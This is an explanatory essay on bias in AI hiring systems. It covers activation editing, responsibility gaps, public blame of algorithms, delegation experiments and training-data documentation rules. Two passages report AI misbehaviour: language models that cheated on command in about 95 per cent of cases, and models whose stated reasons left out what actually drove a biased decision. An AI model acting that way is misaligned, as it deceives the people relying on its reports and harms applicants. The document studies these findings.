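The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u. If one group's average position is 4 and the other's is −2, the midpoint is 1, and an activation at 3.5 moves to 1. Every activation ends up at the same position along u and is otherwise unchanged.

This reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It worked even when the résumé gave no name and indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as the one at Morehouse College, which is historically Black. A college also indicates prestige and region, but the researchers had found the direction for race in a separate set of invented texts, so its effect here is good evidence that the models were inferring race.

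The side effects varied.

| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Candidates accepted with realistic context, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias. That is doubtful for Gemma-3 12B, where acceptance rose by 13.5 points, because raising the less favoured of two equal-sized groups to match the other lifts the overall rate by only half the gap between them. The edit may also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer using the edited model would have to reset its standard and repeat its tests.

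If changing a representation changes the decisions, the representation was part of the cause. Reading the representation provides weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe another model's activations in words or as lists of concepts. They asked it to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the other model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made from the conversation alone, and the same was true for other predicting models.

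All three tools had helped in earlier tests, where investigators had to find an unusual behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. With naturally occurring behaviour, the tools usually detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered. In a hiring case, a tool might detect that a model has registered the candidate's gender, which is unsurprising when the résumé contains "she/her", without showing that gender affected the answer.

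Both reading and editing require access to the model's internals. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't have that access, so secrecy is again the first obstacle. The employer can still change the input and compare the answers.

### Whether people are easier to explain

Human decisions are opaque too. In *The Tyranny of Data?*, Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016) attribute the turn to algorithms partly to the long record of bias and corruption in human decisions about public resources, but they warn against assuming that the algorithms are impartial.

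People also find respectable reasons for biased choices. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess a man or a woman for police chief. Some candidates were well educated and others had experience on the street. Participants considered education more important when the male candidate had it than when he lacked it, which helped the man either way. Claude did much the same with the résumé of Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, except that the participants probably believed their reasons.

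Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can look up which outcome the developers chose to predict, which inputs they allowed and which data they used, and can then rerun the algorithm with one fact changed. A human recruiter cannot reliably report what influenced a decision, and nobody can rerun that decision with a different applicant. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports this argument, because they could retrain a model with a different label and compare the results, which nobody could do with a doctor.

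John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard. Courts and employers accept a person's stated reasons without asking what happened in the person's brain, so it seems unfair to demand a full account of an algorithm's inner workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations.

Scale is one reason for a higher standard. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants of one firm, while a model with the same bias may reject the same people at every firm that uses it. The Karvonen and Marks results provide another reason. If a model's stated reasons can omit what changed the decision, then accepting them because we accept a recruiter's would mean relying on weak evidence for many more decisions. It would be better to require that an algorithm's decision be rerun with one fact changed, a test that cannot be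 done with a person.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say their claim holds only if rules require organisations to keep the necessary records and let investigators use them. The applicant usually has neither the model nor the other applicants' files. If an employer does not keep the prompt, the résumé as the model received it and the version of the model, it cannot reproduce the decision even if a court orders it to. The decision is then harder to examine than a recruiter's, because a tribunal can at least question the recruiter.

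## Judging who is responsible

Suppose an investigator has shown that a hiring system rejected an applicant because of her postcode. The vendor trained the system on the employer's own records, the managers who made the decisions in those records have retired, and the recruiter only followed the score. The investigator knows what caused the rejection, but when the applicant asks who is responsible, each of them can blame another.

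### Why nobody steps forward

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised these barriers for machine learning systems.

Nissenbaum called one barrier to judging responsibility "many hands". So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find the one whose fault caused the harm. Machine learning involves even more people, because somebody has to choose the data, define the task, select a trained model and monitor it in use. Developers also often start from a model that many people at another company built. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) adds the people who supplied, collected and sold the data, and notes that software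 made for one purpose can end up serving another, as when the police take over medical face recognition. Cooper and colleagues think investigators can trace such harms, but Coeckelbergh cautions that this requires records of who did what and when.

Developers can also call an error a bug that nobody could have avoided. In 1996 this was often an excuse, but it is more believable now, because every learned system makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6 per cent. If accuracy drops in use, they may call that a bug too, even if their own negligence caused it. An expected error rate is a particularly poor excuse for bias, since the errors could fall mostly on patients with dark skin.

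A third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet caused the injury but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because only people can be accountable.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products but use terms of service to deny responsibility for what the products do.

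All four barriers hide or deflect a responsibility that somebody has. A more radical argument is that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does.

### The argument that nobody can be blamed

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, set out the reasoning as premises, which in simplified form are these:

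1. We can fairly blame a person for what a machine does only if that person could sufficiently control and predict it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot sufficiently control or predict what it does.
3. So we cannot fairly blame them for what it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn, which seemed unrealistic, or live with the responsibility gap. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), recounts one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on the best behaviour, but cannot predict where it will send a lift on a given morning.

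Lang and colleagues describe a case in which the argument is hard to reject. A radiologist believes that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and orders no biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist relied on the better evidence, and the developers had built a system more accurate than a doctor.

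Definitions of a responsibility gap differ. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that we should assign. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the concept as defective and divides it into problems of knowledge and problems of control. This division is useful in practice because an employer may know that a system is biased but be unable to change it, or be able to change it but not know that it is biased.

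### Four gaps and what would close them

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps, the one in culpability. They recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control", so that the technology and the organisation around it respond to human reasons and match people's abilities.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example | What would help to close it |
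|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | Nobody could have predicted the model's error | An agreed standard of care, so that falling short of it is a fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to one another | A recruiter cannot tell a colleague why she trusted the score | Explanations that users understand, and time to discuss them |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public body | A contractor will not disclose how its benefits system works | Contracts that guarantee access, and a body that can question the experts |
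| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | An engineer thinks fairness is the legal department's concern | Named duties, training, and authority to delay a launch |

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm, while the other three kinds concern what has already happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her company's products benefit the public and that limiting their harms is not her job. Punishing her after an accident would come too late to protect the victims.

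Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. A vendor could pay every claim without explaining any of its system's decisions, and even when a decision is fully explained, nobody may be at fault for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against expecting either explainable AI or new liability rules to solve the whole problem. They also point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning.

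### Whether the gap is real

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Her inability to predict it does not excuse her, because it was a reason to take more care. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Even if such conduct exists, Königs sees little cause for alarm. Careless people can still be blamed, so they still have a reason to be careful, and a person may owe a victim compensation without deserving blame.

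Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. This is partly a dispute about words, since Königs defines a gap without assuming that anyone has reason to complain about it. Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that if a robot makes its own decisions, its makers cannot anticipate them, so it is pointless to demand that they try harder. But this applies only to machines with something like free will, which Champagne says nobody has yet built, so it does not apply to a model that scores job applications.

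Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps occur but deny that they are new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we tolerate this. By their standard, society must reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person and set the tolerated failure rate as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care involves for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it involves for AI. The disputes over fairness measures support this reply, because a developer can hardly claim to have stayed within the tolerated level of bias when there is no agreed way to measure it.

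Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible, and include demanding that they put things right as well as blaming them for what they did. *Responsibility gaps and technology* similarly locates the problem in how we think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. Tigard's reply works well against the claim that nobody has any duties after an accident, but it is less useful to a victim who wants to know whether somebody did wrong.

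John Danaher thinks a responsibility gap can even be welcome. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last bed, are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that. This is a serious point about hospitals, but it gives little support to a biased hiring system, since no employer has to reject people because of their origin.

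A more direct reply is that whoever knowingly uses an unpredictable system has taken the risk. Ezio Di Nucci, whose view Lang and colleagues summarise, holds that people keep their responsibility for a task when they delegate it. If clinicians let an AI system allocate scarce treatment by a weighted lottery, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. The deployer may not be able to predict the output, but it knows this and chose to use the system anyway, often for its own benefit and at other people's risk. The reply also answers the claim that the deployer had no control, since the deployer could have refused to use the system. However, it makes the deployer responsible for taking the risk, and some risks are justified. The radiologist, for example, would have taken a greater risk by ignoring the more accurate system.

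*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that a system that merely optimises cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking the output. This division is sensible, but it does not refute Matthias, who never supposed that the machine would share responsibility. He claimed that the people lack control and foresight, and the machine's limits do not show that people have either.

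### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that after an AI accident there are usually too many responsible people rather than none. Kiener uses "responsible" to mean answerable, meaning that others can rightly ask you for your reasons. You are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if you did everything the duty required.

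The model case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, though a short answer may be enough. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy still gives us reason to do the next best thing. Since the driver can no longer protect the child, the next best thing is to show that her life mattered to him.

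With a self-driving lorry, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users could all meet the same two conditions. Kiener concedes that the argument is an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof, and most philosophers would deny that the driver is responsible. But whether or not "responsible" is the right word, the view's main advantage is that it gives victims someone to question without first having to prove fault, which they usually cannot do from outside the organisation.

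In practice, an applicant with eight answerable parties may get eight short answers, none of which covers the whole decision. Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies voluntarily take on a share of responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can close a gap by declaring that they take responsibility. An employer's declaration would be most useful before the system is introduced, when it can name a person, a budget and a deadline for replies, whereas a declaration made after the harm without these details would add little to an apology.

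### Why bias is easier to foresee

The usual examples in this debate are accidents involving vehicles and weapons. Bias fits the argument less well. Matthias wrote about machines that change their own rules while in operation, but the weights of many screening systems stay fixed after training, so a developer can test the system on a thousand applications before it screens any real applicants. Bias is also a pattern across many decisions, so anyone with the results can compare two groups even if nobody can predict one applicant's score.

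The argument also depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road, but we still blame the driver because the kind of harm was obvious. Similarly, a developer may not guess that a model will penalise a particular postcode, but can foresee that a record of past hiring will contain the preferences of the people who did the hiring. This has been foreseeable since at least the St George's report of 1988. The premise that the makers could not predict the harm is therefore false of bias in general, and true at most of particular patterns that reasonable testing would miss.

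### One hiring record, three verdicts

The invented hiring record from the section on tracing bias to its sources can show how much this matters. Groups A and B each had 400 qualified applicants, and the managers hired 320 of those from A and 160 of those from B.

The developer trains a model on the record, including postcodes, and the employer uses it, but nobody tests it. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, the model rejects all 400 qualified people from B, while the managers would have rejected 240 of them. The managers are to blame for their past decisions if those decisions were due to prejudice, but probably not for the use of their files in training, which nobody had told them about.

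The other 160 rejections come from the cut-off. The developer is responsible for both the label and the cut-off because it chose them and could have found this effect with one test. The employer is responsible for using the model without comparing the groups' selection rates. That comparison needs no technical skill when one group's rate is zero, and the vendor's assurances would be a poor excuse for not making it. The developer and the employer were both careless, so there is no responsibility gap, and neither is less to blame because the other is also at fault.

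**The tests missed a pattern.** This time the developer removes the postcode. A job centre had given a few applicants, all from B, the same CV template, and the managers happened to hire none of them, so the model learns to reject the template. In a test on another 400 qualified applicants from each group, it rejects four, all from B. Four rejections would all fall in one group by chance about one time in eight, so the result is not a clear warning. A matched-pair test with names finds nothing. After the launch, the job centre starts giving the template to everyone, and the model rejects ten qualified people from B a week, 100 in total.

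It is hard to blame anyone for failing to think of the template. But the employer knew that some unknown proxy might have survived the tests, which is a reason to keep monitoring. If a check every four weeks would have revealed the pattern, no one is to blame for roughly the first 40 rejections, but the employer is to blame for the other 60 if it skipped the check. It is answerable, in Kiener's sense, for all 100, and should explain what happened and reconsider those applications. The developer should warn its other customers, who can't call the pattern unforeseeable after that.

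**Five parties each did a reasonable share.** Suppose a job site, a firm that extracts facts from CVs, the vendor of the scoring model, the personnel department that sets the cut-off and the recruiter each handle one step of hiring. Every step passes all the qualified applicants from A and 95 per cent of those from B. Each party tests its own step, finds an impact ratio of 0.95, well above the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, and cannot reasonably improve on it. Of 400 qualified applicants from B, 380 remain after the first step, then 361, 343, 326 and finally 310. The overall ratio is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, which fails the rule.

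Each party is responsible for the 16 to 20 people lost at its own step, but no single step accounts for the total loss of 90. The employer is the obvious party to hold responsible for the total, since it hires in its own name and chose the other parties. It may need their figures to calculate the total, so it should require them by contract. If it could have known that small losses multiply across steps but never checked, it was careless and did not do its own part reasonably. A gap in responsibility remains only if the employer had no realistic way to get the figures.

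Group decisions create this difficulty even without a computer. Suppose three panel members vote separately on whether a candidate is skilled and whether she is reliable, and the rule is to hire her if a majority says yes to each. One member says yes to both, one only to skill and one only to reliability. The rule hires her, although two of the three think she should be rejected. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that procedures of this type can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person dictates the outcome. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different people are responsible for different parts of the result. Few employers would want one person to dictate the outcome, but they can accept fragmented responsibility for the decision and still appoint one person who has to explain the overall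 result and can order changes.

### Duties that do not depend on fault

Sometimes the record is accurate and the injustice lies outside it, as with the lender whose applicants differ in wealth because of past discrimination. Finding a culprit at the lender would not address that injustice. Iris Marion Young, whose account of structural injustice Kasirzadeh applies to algorithms, proposed that people who contribute to unjust social processes through ordinary, accepted behaviour share a responsibility to change those processes. This responsibility is forward-looking and implies no guilt, and people can usually fulfil it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power to change things, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others.

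By these criteria, a large bank should do more than a small one, and more than its customers. It could work with other lenders on ways for people with little credit history to show that they repay their debts. A vendor that supplies the same scoring model to dozens of banks may have the most power, even though it does not itself refuse anyone a loan.

A duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that when autonomous AI agents act, responsibility may be spread so widely that it has no force, and calls for new norms for assigning it. The same could happen here unless somebody turns the shared duty into particular tasks. The duty also seems unlikely to stay free of blame forever, since a bank that did nothing about it for ten years would deserve some. Structural injustice also does not excuse ordinary carelessness, such as an employer's failure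 to test its model.

### How people blame algorithms

Accountability depends partly on whether anyone is angry enough to demand an answer. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues measured this anger in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the central experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave them lower ratings. Half read that a personnel specialist had done the screening and half that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm. A first sample of 240 people had shown no significant difference, so the researchers enlarged the sample. They also found less outrage at algorithmic discrimination in five further replications, which covered race and age as well as gender.

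The participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than a human, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. When another group read that the algorithm's programmers worked for a notoriously sexist company, outrage was as high as for a human. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference in outrage.

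The results for the company are less clear. Even before participants heard of any discrimination, they objected more to an employer that screened with an algorithm (average outrage 24) than to one that used a human (11). Afterwards the averages were 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant. In another study, 225 men judged whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination, and the averages were 49 for the algorithm and 67 for the human. They were judging intent, so the lower figure may be accurate rather than too lenient. Bigman and colleagues do not claim that the reduced outrage is irrational.

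In four studies with 1,252 people, however, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found that participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system was unfair, although it also suggests that people may underreact to discrimination by algorithms. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that lay people spread responsibility across the humans and the AI involved. Public anger is therefore an unreliable guide to who is at fault, and an organisation should not take a lack of complaints as a sign that nobody has a grievance.

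### How people behave when they delegate

The argument that makers and users lack foresight assumes that they would have prevented the harm if they had seen it coming. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In one of its 13 experiments, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

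| How the participant gave the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think that examples and goals let people get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. The lowest figure should be treated with some caution, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so even a small turn away from it counted as cheating. But the differences remained when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

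Delegation does not always have this effect. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they did not ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports better behaviour with delegation in a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about equally considerate towards a language model whether another person had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random.

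The agent's willingness to refuse also matters. Human agents told to cheat as much as possible complied in about 25 to 40 per cent of cases, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a task about declaring income for tax. An explicit ban on cheating at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance most, while general reminders about honesty had much less effect. Newer models may behave differently. Still, an organisation that replaces its recruiters with a model may lose people who would have objected, as the two lecturers at St George's did.

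These experiments were about lying over small sums, not discrimination, so the percentages do not carry over to hiring, but the means of delegation do. An employer that supplies its old hiring records as training data is choosing examples, and one that asks for "people like our best performers" is setting a goal. Neither has explicitly asked for discrimination, and either could sincerely say so afterwards. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding ways of instructing a machine that let people easily claim ignorance of what it will do. An employer can follow this advice by writing down, before training begins, what it wants the system to select for and which differences between groups it would not accept. If the system then produces such a difference, the employer cannot say that it never considered the possibility.

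## Documenting the data and the model

A hiring system may be trained on the decisions of managers who have since retired and whom the vendor never met. An employer that wants to know how those managers decided then depends on records made at the time. Researchers have proposed several standard documents for this purpose, and some developers must now by law publish a summary of their training data.

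### What each document covers

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. Its questions follow the life of a dataset, from why somebody created it and what it contains to how they collected and labelled it, what it is fit for and who maintains it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty of them. Creators are supposed to read them all before collecting any data, because a question they cannot answer well may lead them to collect it differently.

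Gebru and colleagues tested the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the final version spreads them over the other sections. On lawyers' advice, the researchers also replaced compliance questions with factual ones, such as whether and how the people in the data consented. A team can answer those without judging whether it broke the law.

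In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for collections of text. A data statement identifies the variety of language and describes the speakers, so one for the web collections that Deas and colleagues examined would have had to mention how little African American English those collections contained. Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the dataset nutrition label in the same year. It is numerical, showing how often each value of a variable occurs and how often values of different variables occur together.

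These documents are mainly for people deciding whether to train a model on the data, while model cards are for people deciding whether to use the finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 to cover a model's intended uses, test conditions, results and limitations. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people.

The large laboratories also publish system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages and mostly cover safeguards and tests of the model's capabilities and risks. The cards describe the training data much more briefly. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, describes the data by kind of source.

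### A datasheet for the invented hiring record

Suppose the personnel department had filled in a datasheet before giving a developer the hypothetical hiring record, in which managers hired 320 of the 400 qualified applicants from group A and 160 of the 400 from group B. The most important entries follow, with some details added about how the managers worked.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the employer create the data? | To handle job applications, not to train a model |
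| What does the label record? | Whether a manager hired the applicant |
| Who made the labels, and how? | Hiring managers, each deciding alone, with the name and postcode in view. Nobody reviewed their decisions |
| What information is missing? | How the 1,520 rejected applicants would have done in the job |
| Which groups do the data cover? | 1,000 applicants from A and 1,000 from B |
| Could anything lead to unfair treatment? | The postcode indicates the group |
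| For which tasks is the dataset unfit? | Predicting who is qualified, or selecting new applicants |

A careful reader of the answer about who made the labels should have known to find out how these managers had treated each group. The last answer is a plainer warning, but only someone who already suspects the problem can write it. A personnel department that trusted its managers might have written "none known" in good faith, but it could hardly have got the facts about the labels wrong.

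The entry on groups is reassuring because the two groups are the same size. A nutrition label could have reassured the developer too. Taken one at a time, the variables show that half the applicants came from B, 40 per cent were qualified and 24 per cent were hired. Combining group with decision shows that the managers hired 32 per cent of A and 16 per cent of B, but a reader might suppose that A had better applicants. The problem is unmistakable only in a table that combines group, decision and qualification, which shows that the managers hired 80 per cent of the qualified applicants from A and 40 per cent of those from B.

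Someone has to think of making that table, and many organisations don't have the data on group membership that it requires. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also stress that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so a cautious buyer would still check some of the answers against a sample of the files.

### How often developers fill them in

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined every model on the site in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a model card, but those accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers searched each card for the usual sections.

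| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the cards that reported test results usually gave one figure for the whole test set, so a reader could not tell whether the model worked worse for some groups. The tools used to build the models seem to have automatically generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact.

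Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 14,011 of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had documentation cards, but 6,578 of those cards were empty. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86 per cent had all five recommended sections. The section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text in those 100 cards.

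Cards have since become more common. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected everything public on the site up to September 2026 and found cards for 66 per cent of some three million models and 71 per cent of about a million datasets. These figures include empty cards. They also cite a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 cards for popular datasets, in which only 3.5 per cent of the cards described the source of the data and 6.8 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a separate survey of 159,000 models, in which training datasets were disclosed for 14 per cent and any information about bias was given for 18 per cent.

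More than 90 per cent of the 100 model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) described the model's architecture, but only about 20 per cent covered how to interpret its results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that such documents serve developers better than the people who deploy or oversee a model. It also cites evidence that models often perform differently in independent use than their providers claim. An employer therefore can't assume that the accuracy figure on a card will hold for its own applicants.

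The largest companies disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, against 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7, partly because the test was stricter, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing its training used, although it still had one of the highest scores.

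Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five indicators on the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources, while IBM met all 34. A company can therefore publish this information and stay in business, though IBM may have had less to lose by doing so. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from revealing what data they used to train their models.

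Developers can publish a model's weights without fully documenting its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Recording the work behind the labels

A complete dataset card can still omit the people who labelled the data. In 2022, Milagros Miceli and colleagues, who worked with annotators at outsourcing companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, proposed that developers document how a dataset is produced as well as what it contains. This documentation would include the annotators' instructions and working conditions.

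The instructions given to annotators can show where a biased label came from. If text in African American English gets lower ratings for "professional tone", readers who see only the ratings may blame the annotators. The instructions would show that the company chose the category and never defined it.

Annotators' pay is also evidence about the quality of the labels, and a buyer can use it without seeing any of them. Suppose a company pays annotators five cents for each résumé they rate. To earn $12 an hour, an annotator has to rate 240 résumés an hour, or one every 15 seconds. That is too little time to assess a career, so many ratings will depend on whatever stands out, such as the name or the last employer.

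Datasheets already include a question about who collected the data and what they earned. The transparency index has separate indicators for the instructions and for annotators' pay, location and legal protections. These are among twelve indicators on how companies acquire data, on which the average score was 31 per cent.

### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it. Developers have until 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties but still have to publish the summary.

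The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a template that developers must use, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that compiles the completed summaries, lists what they contain. For text, images, audio and video, the developer gives a broad range for the amount of data and the date collection ended, and answers yes or no for each category of source. There is no official register, so anyone who wants a summary has to find it on the developer's site.

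About 20 public summaries were missing when enforcement began, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now covers 80 summaries and criticises them as vague, incomplete and hard to find. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

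Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 of 4.2 million cards on Hugging Face mentioned the Act. Many of the other models are probably too specialised for these duties to apply, so the omission doesn't prove that their developers broke the law. In 955 of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, developers said that the model complied or named who was responsible for compliance, often in a sentence or two and with little about how compliance was achieved. Some owners passed the responsibility on to users. One claimed an exemption because training had used less computing than a threshold the owner attributed to the Act, but that threshold appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

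California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these topics include the sources of the data, the dates of collection and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information.

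Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it violates several constitutional rights and that the company's datasets are trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains that the judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and a decision was expected before the end of the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

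Neither law gives much help to an employer that buys a hiring system. A summary that lists a range of data sizes and a "yes" beside web pages does not show how a language model will treat a cover letter in African American English. A vendor that trains a simple scoring model on past applications does not have to publish a summary at all, because its model is neither general-purpose nor generative. The AI Act separately requires documentation for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed these requirements to 2027 and 2028. Until then, an employer that wants a datasheet has to ask for one in the contract.

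### Why the documents fall short

Nobody has read all the text that trains a language model. At one minute per document, a person working full time would need about 2,700 years to read a collection of 300 million documents. Developers therefore use programs to describe such collections, and the programs make mistakes. For instance, an honest data statement based on the classifier that Deas and colleagues checked would have badly overstated the amount of African American English.

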